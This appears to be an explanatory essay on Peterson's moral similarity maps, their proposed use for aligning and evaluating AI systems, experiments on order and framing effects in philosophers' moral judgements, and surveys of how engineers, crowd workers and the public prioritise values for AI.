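Peterson collected ratings for ten cases from 583 of his students. In his table, 0 means that two cases are fully similar from a moral point of view, and 7 means that they have no moral similarity at all. These are the distances among four of the cases:

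| | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 5 | 4.8 | | |
| Case 7 | 4.5 | 0.9 | |
| Case 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

The students thought cases 5 and 7 were almost the same moral problem, and that both were very different from case 4. A map can easily show this, with 5 and 7 side by side and 4 far away. Case 8 is harder to place. The distance from 7 to 5 is 0.9 and from 5 to 8 is 2.5, so on a map 7 and 8 could be at most 3.4 apart, but the students' ratings put them 4.4 apart. No map can reproduce all three numbers, so multidimensional scaling looks for the map with the smallest overall error. Peterson compares this to drawing the globe on flat paper, which makes northern countries such as Sweden and Canada look too large. Part of the misfit may arise because different students rated different pairs, with between 30 and 52 students rating each pair.

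### Five principles and their regions

Peterson proposes five principles for questions about technology. Each gives a condition that an option must meet to be right in the cases the principle covers. The example cases come from Verheyen and Peterson's survey.

| Principle | An option is right only if | Example case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | no alternative has a larger surplus of benefits over costs for everyone affected | Which design improvements in cars should come first |
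| Precautionary | people take reasonable precautions against uncertain but non-negligible threats | The launch of the space shuttle Challenger |
| Sustainability | it doesn't significantly deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term | Biodiesel in transport |
| Autonomy | it doesn't reduce the independence, self-government or freedom of the people affected | Internet censorship in China |
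| Fairness | it doesn't lead to unfair inequalities among the people affected | Broadband access in North Dakota |

The paradigm cases divide the map into Voronoi regions, each containing every point that is closer to its paradigm case than to any other. The border between two regions therefore runs halfway between their paradigm cases. If a new case falls in the precautionary region, the precautionary principle applies to it.

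A researcher can choose the paradigm cases before drawing the map. Peterson's best candidate is the Challenger case, about launching the shuttle in January 1986 after several warnings of leaks. Of the 583 students, 89.5% thought the precautionary principle should apply. Peterson considers this practically unanimous for a survey of students, who don't always read a question before answering it. Alternatively, a researcher can find the cases to which most people applied a given principle and place the paradigm at the average position of those cases.

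When Peterson used average positions, all but two cases lay in the region of the principle that most students had chosen for them. The exceptions were precautionary cases that fell in the sustainability and fairness regions. Peterson takes the overall agreement as a sign that the students' views are coherent. However, the method makes some of this agreement likely, because a case helps determine the position of the paradigm it is then compared with.

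A principle can also have more than one paradigm case, and then regions can overlap. On one of Peterson's maps, a case fell under either the cost-benefit or the precautionary principle, depending on which of two precautionary paradigms he used. He thinks actions in such a grey area are both right and wrong to some degree. Elsewhere on the map, only one principle applies. Shea (2019), in a review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, points out that the other principles then get no weight, whereas medical ethicists usually balance their principles against each other.

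### Using the map in AI

Peterson has proposed this method for aligning autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. One common approach is to give a system a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and have it pick the action with the highest expected utility. Someone then has to decide in advance what number to assign to a broken leg or a late arrival. Under Peterson's method, the system would place its situation on the map and apply the principle of the nearest paradigm case. The designers wouldn't need to write a utility function beforehand or decide which ethical theory is correct.

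The designers would still need human ratings, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten cases to 4,950 for a hundred. *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* mentions an alternative in which participants build the similarity space directly instead of rating pairs, which could save some of this work. The designers also need a way to place situations that nobody has rated. Peterson suggests that computers might one day make the comparisons. Shea doubts that the method is ready for this, because in real cases people still have to decide which paradigm is most similar and what the terms in a principle mean.

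A map could also be used to test a finished model. Peterson and Gärdenfors addressed the problem of measuring value alignment in 2023. In principle, a developer could have a model rate the pairs that people have already rated, and compare its distances with theirs. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) makes a related comparison between the structure of language models' value priorities and a human reference. The same model can reproduce people's trade-offs in some regions of the moral space and show weak or negative correspondence in others, which a single overall score would hide. Any such test needs a group of people as its reference, and if philosophers and engineers had different maps, a model could be well aligned with one group and badly aligned with the other.

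### How another group could move a case

Suppose a city wants to run driverless buses at night. The buses would probably prevent some accidents, but nobody has long-term data on how they fail. Imagine that students rate this case's distance from the car-design case as 2.1 and from the Challenger case as 2.6. The car-design case is nearer, so the cost-benefit principle applies, and the city should run the buses if doing so produces the largest net benefit.

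If philosophers rated the same distances as 2.7 and 2.2, the Challenger case would be nearer for them. The precautionary principle would then apply, and the city would have to take reasonable precautions first, even if people died because of the delay. The two groups would differ by only 0.6 on one distance and 0.4 on the other, on a scale that runs to 7.

If a developer pools the ratings, the result depends on how many people from each group take part, so whoever recruits the panel could decide the case by choosing its mix. With 40 philosophers and 60 students, the average distances are 2.34 from the car-design case and 2.44 from Challenger, so the cost-benefit principle applies. With 60 philosophers and 40 students, the distances are 2.46 and 2.36, so the precautionary principle applies. The two distances are equal when the panel is split evenly.

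Most differences between groups would not have this effect. If the students had put the buses 1.0 from the car-design case and 4.5 from Challenger, the philosophers could have disagreed by a point on both distances and still applied the same principle. The choice of group matters only when groups differ about cases near a border, which are also likely to be the cases people find difficult.

### What the philosophers and students answered

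Peterson surveyed 240 philosophers as well as the 583 students. He reports that the two groups' similarity judgements were almost the same, so the five principles had roughly the same sizes and relative positions on the two maps. He thinks this suggests that the results are not arbitrary. It also counts against the idea that training in philosophy gives people a very different sense of which moral problems are alike.

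"Almost the same" could still mean differences of half a point, which would be enough to move the buses. The two groups also seem to have differed when Peterson asked which principle should apply. According to Shea, only 41% of the professional philosophers chose the sustainability principle for a climate-change case that Peterson had treated as a paradigm case for that principle. Shrader-Frechette, in another review of *The Ethics of Technology*, says that a majority of respondents chose sustainability for the case about greenhouse gases. If both reviewers are right, the students must have chosen it more often than the philosophers.

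Peterson suggested that many of the philosophers were American, and that Americans are generally sceptical about climate change. Shea doubts that this is true of professional philosophers. The students were also at a university in Texas, so nationality doesn't easily explain why they chose sustainability more often. The philosophers may have been considering things the case description didn't mention, such as fairness to poor countries. This is only a guess, but it would explain how the two groups could broadly agree about similarity and still choose different principles.

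Peterson treats the students in these surveys as laypeople, not as designers of AI systems, and he didn't design the surveys as a contest between philosophers and engineers. He concludes that "folk", the Swedish word for people in general, are quite good at judging moral similarity coherently. A student taking an ethics course may never have had to choose between a launch date and a safety test, or to defend a product to an employer. If such work changes how engineers judge moral cases, a survey of students won't detect it. The students were also Peterson's own, so some of them may have picked up his way of thinking about the cases.

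### How many judges a map needs

Verheyen and Peterson later ran a more demanding survey of 475 students in a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M. Each student rated the similarity of all 45 pairs formed from ten cases and chose a principle for each case. Students chose the principles first in Survey A and rated similarity first in Survey B. Verheyen and Peterson removed students who failed an attention check, or who said they had not understood the instructions or had not tried hard enough. This left 392 students, with 173 in Survey A and 219 in Survey B.

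The average ratings had a reliability of .99 in both surveys, where 1 would mean no random error. The two maps looked much alike, so seeing the principles first made no apparent difference. Individual students agreed much less with one another. The average correlation between two students' ratings was only .29 in Survey A and .23 in Survey B, and their agreement on the choice of principle, measured by kappa, was .44 and .47, respectively. Only 9% of the students matched all ten cases with the principles Verheyen and Peterson intended.

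These numbers are compatible because averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals. If two people's ratings have an average correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k people's ratings is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 173 students and a correlation of .29, the formula gives .99. With 17 students it gives .87, close to the .88 that Verheyen and Peterson found when they repeatedly drew samples of that size. For a panel of five it gives .67, or .60 with Survey B's correlation of .23, so a second panel of five recruited the same way could easily produce noticeably different averages.

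Maps are even more sensitive to the size of the group. Verheyen and Peterson drew 100 random samples of each of several sizes and made a map from each. They then tested whether each map fitted its ratings better than maps made from random or shuffled numbers. This is the share of samples that failed at least one test:

| Students in each sample | Survey A, flat map | Survey B, flat map | Survey A, three dimensions | Survey B, three dimensions |
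|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 40 | 19% | 14% | 28% | 9% |
| 80 | 6% | 3% | 14% | 1% |

If philosophers vary as much as these students, a developer who asked only 20 of them to draw up a moral map would therefore be taking a considerable risk. Comparing 20 philosophers with 20 engineers would be riskier still, since their maps could differ even if the two professions judged alike on average. Peterson's earlier samples of 583 and 240 are much larger, but at most 52 students rated any one pair, so his student map is less reliable than one would expect from the total number of students.

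A study might need fewer experts than students if the experts agree with each other more. If the correlation between two philosophers were .5, the average of five philosophers' judgements would have a reliability of .83. Matching that would take about 12 students with a correlation of .29. Anyone relying on a small expert panel should first measure how well the experts agree. High agreement would make their map more repeatable, though not necessarily more accurate.

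Small panels are also much more reliable for clear cases than for unclear ones. In Survey A, 86% of students chose the precautionary principle for the Challenger case. If we drew five such students at random, at least three would choose it about 98% of the time. For a case about the cost of carbon dioxide emissions, the most popular choice was the cost-benefit principle, but only 46% of students chose it. At least three of five would choose it only about 43% of the time. A developer who tested a panel only on paradigm cases could therefore overestimate its reliability on harder cases, where its answers depend more on who is on it.

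When Verheyen and Peterson used only one case for each principle, most of their maps failed the test against shuffled ratings, even with the full samples. The structure came mainly from the high similarity between the two cases they had written for each principle, and the maps captured small distances better than large ones. This suggests that a map is most trustworthy when a new case closely resembles a familiar one, and less helpful when the case is far from every paradigm, which is when a designer would most want guidance.

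It is unclear why individuals disagreed. Students whose similarity ratings fitted the group map badly also tended to choose unintended principles, with correlations between .26 and .35. They may have viewed the cases differently but consistently. Carelessness would produce the same pattern, however, since someone who answers at random will do badly on both tasks. The attention checks make carelessness less likely but can't rule it out, and Verheyen and Peterson say the origin of the differences needs more research.

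### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette's main objection is that the question "How similar are these cases from a moral point of view?" is incomplete, because two cases may be alike in their risk of catastrophe but very different in fairness. She argues that if one person is thinking about catastrophe and another about fairness, their ratings don't measure the same thing, and there is little justification for averaging them. Lokhorst (2018) raises the same problem in a review of the same book and lists more than a hundred virtues that a respondent could have in mind, such as acceptance and zeal.

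Peterson answers that people may not be able to make accurate comparisons along dimensions a researcher has chosen, so it is better to ask for an overall judgement and interpret the dimensions afterwards. He adds that this is normal practice in multidimensional scaling, and that his critics seem unfamiliar with the technique. Shrader-Frechette had already asked why people who can't judge similarity in fairness or risk should be any better at judging an unspecified moral similarity. Interpreting the dimensions afterwards is also partly guesswork. Peterson suggests that his roughly represent freedom, uncertainty and time. Shea finds this plausible but would have liked more argument for it.

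The 2020 survey was meant to answer the objection with data. Verheyen and Peterson argue that if each respondent had used a private idea of similarity, the averages would not have been so stable and the cases written for the same principle would not have grouped together. These results do show that the ratings weren't random, but a stable average does not require a shared concept. Suppose half of all students think about fairness and rate the distance between two cases as 1, while the other half think about catastrophe and rate it as 5. Any large random sample will give an average close to 3, so the reliability will be very high even though no student believes the distance is 3.

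Verheyen and Peterson have better evidence from an analysis that allowed for individual differences. It weighted the dimensions of the group map separately for each student, stretching the map along the dimensions that mattered more to that student and shrinking it along the others. No student had weights close to zero, which would have meant that the shared dimensions had nothing to do with their ratings. The students therefore seem to have used overlapping considerations but given them different importance. That weakens Shrader-Frechette's claim that their answers don't connect with each other at all, but the practical problem remains, because students who give the dimensions different importance may classify a borderline case differently.

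The same issue affects comparisons between professions. Two groups could have the same average map because their members think alike, or because both contain a similar mixture of people who think differently. Peterson's finding that philosophers and students gave almost the same ratings fits either explanation. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare the variation within each group as well as the averages.

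Shrader-Frechette also thinks the case descriptions are too thin, and she suspects that they predetermined the results. Peterson's greenhouse-gas case quoted a United Nations climate report on rising emissions but left out the costs of acting, the unequal harm to poor countries and the threat to their people's freedom. She is not surprised that most respondents chose sustainability. Her other example is the case about Germany's decision to give up nuclear power. It mentioned the meltdowns at Fukushima but not the subsidies for nuclear energy or who pays after an accident, and most respondents chose the precautionary principle.

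Verheyen and Peterson's survey gives her some support. Their new case about the cost of carbon dioxide emissions also concerned the climate, but 46% of the students in Survey A and 55% in Survey B chose the cost-benefit principle, against 33% and 27% for sustainability. The two surveys differed in both respondents and cases, so this isn't a clean test of wording. A cleaner test would randomly split each group and give each half a different description of the same decision. If judgements differed more between descriptions than between philosophers and engineers, a developer would have more reason to worry about the choice of case writers than the choice of judges.

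### Why these five principles?

Peterson claims in his book that the five principles are necessary and jointly sufficient for analysing ethical issues about technology. Lokhorst replies that Peterson doesn't prove this. Four or six paradigm cases would divide a map just as neatly as five, so the geometry doesn't support choosing five. Lokhorst asks why Peterson left out the maximin principle, which recommends the option with the least bad worst outcome, and why he didn't use a statistical technique such as factor analysis to discover which principles matter. Lokhorst thinks the five look like a list of currently fashionable topics in engineering ethics.

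Verheyen and Peterson say the list can be revised if new cases arise that the five principles can't plausibly handle. This position is easier to defend than the claim in the book. They also point out that students who rated similarity before seeing the principles still grouped the cases as expected. Few students rejected all five principles, with "none of the principles listed here" accounting for at most 3% of the choices in Survey A and 4% in Survey B.

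However, Verheyen and Peterson had selected the ten cases to fit the five principles, so few students were likely to find that none applied. To find missing principles, they would need cases chosen without the list in mind. Their results also leave some doubt about whether there should be five principles. The autonomy and fairness cases overlapped on a two-dimensional map and separated only in three dimensions, and students often applied one of these principles to a case meant for the other. Verheyen and Peterson accept that someone could take this as a reason to prefer four principles.

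The diagnosis case shows how much the choice of principles can matter. The patient's wish for privacy falls under autonomy, but the mother's claim to honesty has no obvious place because none of the five principles forbids deception as such. A system that used Peterson's list might therefore treat the request as a question about the patient's autonomy, however carefully philosophers or engineers had rated the cases. Peterson wrote the principles for technology and doesn't claim that they cover family life, but a chatbot that answers all kinds of requests would need a longer list.

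### From a principle to a decision

Philosophers and engineers could agree completely about the map and still disagree about what to do. If they all put the driverless buses in the precautionary region, the principle would require "reasonable" measures against "non-negligible" threats. An engineer might consider six months of tests reasonable, while a philosopher might ask for two years. Shrader-Frechette criticises Peterson's principles for containing words like these, since people can use them to justify opposite actions. Similarity ratings don't show how each group would interpret such words. To compare the groups' verdicts, researchers would also have to ask what the city should do.

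Another difficulty is whether anyone should follow the map that a group produces. Peterson says in his book that he won't try to settle whether a majority's opinion is a good approximation of the morally correct one. Shrader-Frechette finds this hard to square with Peterson's claim that the method tells people what is right or wrong in each case. Verheyen and Peterson say more clearly that their data describe the moral opinions people actually hold, and that no recommendation follows from the data alone. Using the map to give advice about a new case requires the added premise that people's similarity judgements are, on average, reasonably accurate.

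Their survey can't test that premise, because a reliability of .99 means only that another large group of similar students would give nearly the same averages. Peterson's philosophers gave similar ratings despite having much more training, which provides a partial check. But McGrath considers this kind of check insufficient because it compares one set of moral judgements with another. Even without the premise, a map can show when someone treats two cases differently despite rating them as alike. A developer could then ask that person to explain the difference or change one of the judgements.

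## Experiments on whether philosophers judge moral cases more reliably

If Singer is right that philosophers know the arguments and can guard against bias, irrelevant details should sway them less than they sway other people. Researchers have tested this by changing details of a moral case that shouldn't matter, such as which case comes before it, or whether the text mentions people saved or people killed. An experimenter can run such a test without knowing the right answer, which avoids part of McGrath's objection that nobody can check moral experts independently.

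Philosophers often use verdicts on imaginary cases as evidence for or against a theory, but experiments on students have shown that such verdicts can change for irrelevant reasons. The usual reply, known as the expertise defence, is that students are the wrong people to test. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this reply works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better.

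### An order effect in two trolley cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside universities. One part of the experiment used two well-known cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar, which kills him. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad".

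Some participants saw Switch first and others saw Push first. Everyone read the same two cases, so if order made no difference, roughly the same share of each group should have given the two actions the same rating. The shares were in fact quite different:

| Participants who rated Push and Switch the same | Switch first | Push first | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
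| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Academics from other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |

The shift arises because people hold their view of Push more firmly than their view of Switch. Someone who sees Switch first will often accept diverting the boxcar, then condemn pushing the man, without making the two ratings match. Someone who sees Push first condemns it, notices that Switch also involves killing one person to save five, and rates Switch more harshly to match. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists several other studies in which people judged Switch more harshly after a case like Push.

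Assuming the two groups of philosophers were otherwise alike, at least 19% of philosophers would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. The true figure could be higher, since shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The experiment is evidence against the idea that philosophers' judgements are much more stable than other people's, but it doesn't show that they are less stable, because the differences between the rows of the table are small enough to be due to chance.

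The questionnaire ended with a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Many philosophers use this principle to explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the principle, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. A developer who took a majority vote on the principle would therefore have gotten a different result depending on which case the philosophers saw first.

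The shift was larger when the order of a second pair of cases encouraged the same kind of answer. That pair concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home without harming anyone. Seventy percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when both orders encouraged them to treat the cases within each pair differently, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

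Some of the change in the ratings could be due to people reasonably learning from the first case they see. Push might draw attention to the person on the side track, and taking him more seriously in Switch would then not be a mistake. Learning explains the answers about the principle less well, because by then all the philosophers had read every case and had the same information.

Order had no such effect on the non-philosophers' answers about the principle. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't connect an abstract question with cases they had read much earlier. On this interpretation, philosophers' training helped them see which principle would justify their ratings, but those ratings depended partly on the order of the cases.

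### Specialists and time to reflect

The 2012 result left open several ways expertise might still help. Perhaps only specialists, or philosophers who had already made up their minds, have stable judgments, or perhaps the participants answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested these possibilities with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They excluded the university departments they had contacted for the earlier study.

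They asked half the participants for considered answers. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case, and the instructions encouraged them to think of arguments on both sides and of different ways to describe the case. Their median response time for the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants. This group also gave the two trolley cases the same rating less often, in 39% of responses instead of 54%, so thinking for longer did affect their answers, but the order effect was no smaller.

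Across all participants, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. On this scale 4 means "neither good nor bad", so the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Push moved less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of participants who rated the two cases the same rose from 24% with Switch first to 45% with Push first. The study found no difference between philosophers and other academics in how much order affected their ratings, though it was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small one. In one analysis of how often people rated the cases the same, the order effect was slightly smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

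Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics did no better. Of those who saw Switch first, 26% rated the two cases the same, compared with 56% of those who saw Push first. For all other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift might be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 of them and the researchers compared many subgroups. But there is no sign of the smaller shift that a defender of specialists would expect.

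About 77% of philosophers said they knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and 40% said they already had a stable opinion. The order of the cases affected philosophers who reported stable opinions as much as it affected the others, even though one would expect them to remember what they had always thought. A developer therefore can't find stable annotators just by asking people whether their views are stable. The order effect surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They still doubt that order would sway philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on these cases, but they had no evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

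The 2012 finding about principles replicated less well. In the new study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the 2012 result. The margin of error rules out a 16-point shift like the one in 2012. But many of these philosophers had been told to reflect, or had seen a version of Push in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Only 66 took part under conditions close to the original, too few to tell whether the first result was due to chance.

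Some evidence suggested that cases can affect principles in another way. The researchers asked philosophers whether harming one person to help several is better, worse or the same when the harm is personal and face-to-face. Among those who had seen the trapdoor version, 32% said personal harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. The order effect on verdicts has held up well, but the evidence that cases also change philosophers' principles is mixed.

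### People saved or people killed

The 2015 study also tested framing, which means describing the same facts in different words. In one case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths, so they were told that 600 people will die under Programme A. A similar case about a nuclear accident used different numbers.

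Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when the first case they saw described people saved, and 79% chose it when that case described deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. The wording therefore shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and other academics' by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Philosophers who knew about framing effects were no less affected than those who did not.

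Some researchers suggest that these answers are reasonable. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make Programme A look better in the first version and worse in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have had the same effect in the second case people saw, but the second answers moved towards what people chose under the opposite wording, as if the first case had influenced them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also think that experts would know the numbers were meant to be exact, but they accept that another explanation might make the answers rational.

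Adding options to a case can also change how people judge it. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that people would no longer object to pushing the heavy man if they also had several other options that ought to be irrelevant. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports a test of this with lay people and moral philosophers. Adding the options raised ratings of pushing, and it affected the philosophers no less than the lay people.

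These effects are a problem for developers because they shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction. If everyone sees Push before Switch, hiring ten times as many philosophers will give a more precise estimate of what philosophers think after seeing Push, but it won't remove the influence of Push. In the diagnosis case, an annotator who has just judged a request to hide a crime might judge the cover story more harshly. The effect may not be as large as in the trolley problem, since most requests to a chatbot are less extreme. A developer can reduce the problem by varying the order of cases, using more than one wording and comparing the results.

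### A reversed bias that may not exist

Tobia and colleagues varied who had to act in a moral dilemma. They gave 62 professional philosophers and 40 undergraduates a story in which a traveller comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if the traveller kills one. For some participants the traveller was "you", and for others he was a man called Jim. Everyone said whether the traveller was morally obligated to shoot the one captive.

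In a second experiment, 49 philosophers judged whether "you" or a man called John may divert a trolley, as in Switch. Tobia and colleagues compared the philosophers' answers with those Nadelhoffer and Feltz had collected from undergraduates in 2008.

| Participants who answered yes | Philosophers, "you" | Philosophers, Jim or John | Students, "you" | Students, Jim or John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller is obligated to shoot | 36% | 9% | 19% | 53% |
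| The bystander may divert the trolley | 89% | 64% | 65% | 90% |

Few moral theories allow you to do something but forbid Jim to do it in exactly the same situation. Both groups seemed to make this distinction, but the students were more willing to say that another man should kill, while the philosophers were more willing to say that they themselves should. In these results, philosophers' intuitions differed from other people's, as the expertise defence requires, but they were not better.

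The actor-observer result is poor evidence against philosophers, however, because the samples were small and later tests did not replicate it. If half of the 62 philosophers read each version of the first story, the 27-point gap comes from about eight people. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested for the same bias as part of a much broader experiment on moral philosophers and lay people. They found no significant effect in either group and think there is probably none. They also cite another failed replication.

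Horvath and Wiegmann tested four other effects. The first was the effect of saved or killed wording in a disease-style case. The second test changed only the final question in a story about a man on a pier, who can draw a shark away from five swimmers but will cause it to kill a fisherman. Participants said whether he should do this, with the result described as either "the five swimmers being saved" or "the fisherman being killed". The third effect was mental accounting, the tendency to treat equal costs differently depending on how one groups them. The fourth was the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar one look better.

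Averaged across the five cases, framing affected both philosophers and lay people. The effect was larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. When each case was tested separately, only the disease-style wording had a significant effect on philosophers, while lay people also responded to the wording of the shark question. With a weaker statistical test, philosophers showed three of the five effects and lay people four.

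Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have a real advantage in some cases, especially the shark case. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two groups don't differ significantly. The researchers also didn't correct for testing five effects, which makes a chance finding more likely. The disease result would survive such a correction. In an online discussion of the study, one of the researchers accepted that the shark result would not, but still expected it to replicate.

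Another participant in that discussion questioned whether the shark wording was irrelevant. Mentioning the fisherman's death might suggest that the man on the pier wants to kill him, and some people think intentions matter morally. The researchers answered that nothing in the story suggests this, so lay people who read it that way would be misunderstanding the case. If so, philosophers' advantage may be that they read more carefully, which would still be useful in an annotator. Clearer case descriptions might give crowd workers the same advantage.

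### Why a stable judgement can still be wrong

These experiments measure whether judgements stay the same when something irrelevant changes, not whether they are correct. Suppose Push and Switch are morally equivalent. Then 54% of the philosophers in the 2012 experiment were right when they saw the cases in one order, and 73% in the other. If the cases are not equivalent, at most 46% were right in the first order and 27% in the second. Order changed how many philosophers were right, but the experiment can't show which order gave the better answers.

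The more stable of two groups may also be the less accurate. If philosophers gave the correct verdict 90% of the time in one order and 75% in the other, while crowd workers gave it 60% of the time in both, only the philosophers would show an order effect. A developer who wanted correct labels should still choose the philosophers. Tobia and colleagues accept that philosophers could be much more reliable when no bias is at work. They reply that defenders of philosophers must supply evidence for this, and like McGrath, they see the lack of an independent check as an obstacle.

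Instability is still some reason for caution about philosophers' judgements. If a philosopher would have given the opposite answer after reading the same cases in another order, at least one of the two answers is wrong, assuming the question has a single correct answer. The experiments therefore weaken one argument for preferring philosophers' labels, that they would be more consistent, but don't show that crowd workers' labels are just as accurate.

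The experiments also provide little evidence about engineers in particular, because the comparison groups were students, lay people and academics from other fields. The 2015 study found that, overall, philosophers rated Push and Switch as slightly less bad than other academics did, and were slightly less likely to choose the risky programme. These differences were very small compared with the effects of order and wording.

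### Asking philosophers for reasons

Many defenders of philosophers would say that these experiments test the wrong skill. Philosophers mostly develop arguments, find objections and work out what a principle implies, often over months. Rating a paragraph on a seven-point scale takes less than a minute and involves little of this work. Even participants who had to reflect typically spent only a minute or two on each case, and they worked alone, without the criticism from colleagues that philosophers rely on.

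Some evidence suggests that philosophers are unusually good at reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite Kuhn (1991), who found that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. They also cite Livengood and colleagues (2010), who found that philosophers did better on a short maths test designed to elicit intuitive wrong answers. It isn't clear that training caused these differences, since people who reason well may be more likely to study philosophy, but the cause matters less to a developer hiring annotators than whether they reason well.

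The main worry about this defence is that philosophers may use the skill to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons. Schwitzgebel read the 2012 results this way. Jeremy Pierce, a commenter on his post, objected that some moral philosophers think people ought to adjust their principles to fit their verdicts on cases. On that view, the philosophers were using a sound method. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle chosen this way might still be true, but that it is worrying if the choice depends on something the philosopher would not accept as a reason. His answer is fair, but the 2015 study didn't find the same order effect on principles, so nobody knows how often the problem occurs.

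If philosophers are better at arguing than at giving quick verdicts, developers should ask them for arguments. Others can then check whether a reason, such as the risk of infection in the diagnosis case, applies to similar cases, and reject it if they find it unconvincing.

Philosophers could also write scoring criteria, as they have for some moral datasets. For example, a response might earn points for asking whether anyone else's health is at risk, and lose points for supplying a lie when the patient could decline to answer. Crowd workers or engineers could then apply these criteria to thousands of responses. A mistaken criterion would do more damage than a mistaken label because it affects every response. But it would be easier to spot, since it is written down.

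A developer could ask philosophers to write the criteria before they see the responses to be scored, to guard against reasons invented afterwards. The developer could also give two groups of philosophers the same example cases in different orders and see whether they write similar criteria. Someone would still have to make a moral judgement about whether the mother's claim to honesty is worth two points or five, and philosophers have no proven advantage in making that judgement.

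### How people rate moral advice

Researchers can also look for moral expertise by asking people whose advice they find better. Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column in *The New York Times*. Participants rated the model's advice slightly higher on average, including for how thoughtful, trustworthy and correct it seemed.

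This shows that people can find a model's moral advice at least as convincing as a distinguished philosopher's, but it is weaker evidence of expertise than a stability test would be. If an adviser gives opposite verdicts on the same case because its wording changed, an observer can recognise the failure without knowing the right answer. Ratings of advice do not provide this check, since a reader may prefer an answer because it is clearer, kinder or longer, or, as McGrath would expect, because it agrees with what the reader already believes.

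People may also be looking for good character in a moral adviser. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that lay people associate moral experts with a virtuous character. Readers can't tell from a few paragraphs whether a columnist behaves well, and it is unclear what behaving well would mean for a language model.

Philosophers' opinion of their own expertise has a similar weakness. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, most of whom believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They may be right, but in the 2015 experiment, philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem gave no more stable judgements than the other philosophers did.

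Ratings are better evidence of whether people will take advice than of whether the advice is reliable. That matters to a company that wants users to trust its chatbot. It could also matter to anyone worried about the chatbot's influence, because a model that people find more convincing than an ethicist could spread a moral mistake to many users. To test whether the model's advice is also more reliable, researchers could give the model and several philosophers the same dilemmas in different orders and wordings, and count how often each one's verdict changes.

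## Surveys comparing engineers, philosophers and the public

Experiments on order and wording test how steady people's judgements are, but a developer also needs to know whether the groups want different things. Two groups with equally steady judgements could still disagree about whether greater fairness justifies lower accuracy. Peterson found that philosophers and engineering students grouped cases in much the same way, but his students weren't building AI systems. Other researchers have surveyed people who do. The best-known surveys each cover only some of the groups, so comparing all the groups means using questions that don't quite match.

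### AI practitioners, crowd workers and the US public

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest comparison. A survey company recruited 743 people to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. The researchers also surveyed 755 crowd workers and 175 AI practitioners, meaning people who said their work involved AI or machine learning. Of the practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at a large technology company. The researchers excluded everyone who failed more than one attention check, leaving 516 members of the public, 607 crowd workers and 140 practitioners.

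Participants first picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12, each with a short explanation. They then rated how important some of these values were in particular settings, such as a clinic that predicts disease or a company that recommends films. Finally, they chose between values in conflict. In one question, developers learn that treating everyone equally may make a system less accurate, and participants chose whether the developers should prioritize equal treatment or accuracy.

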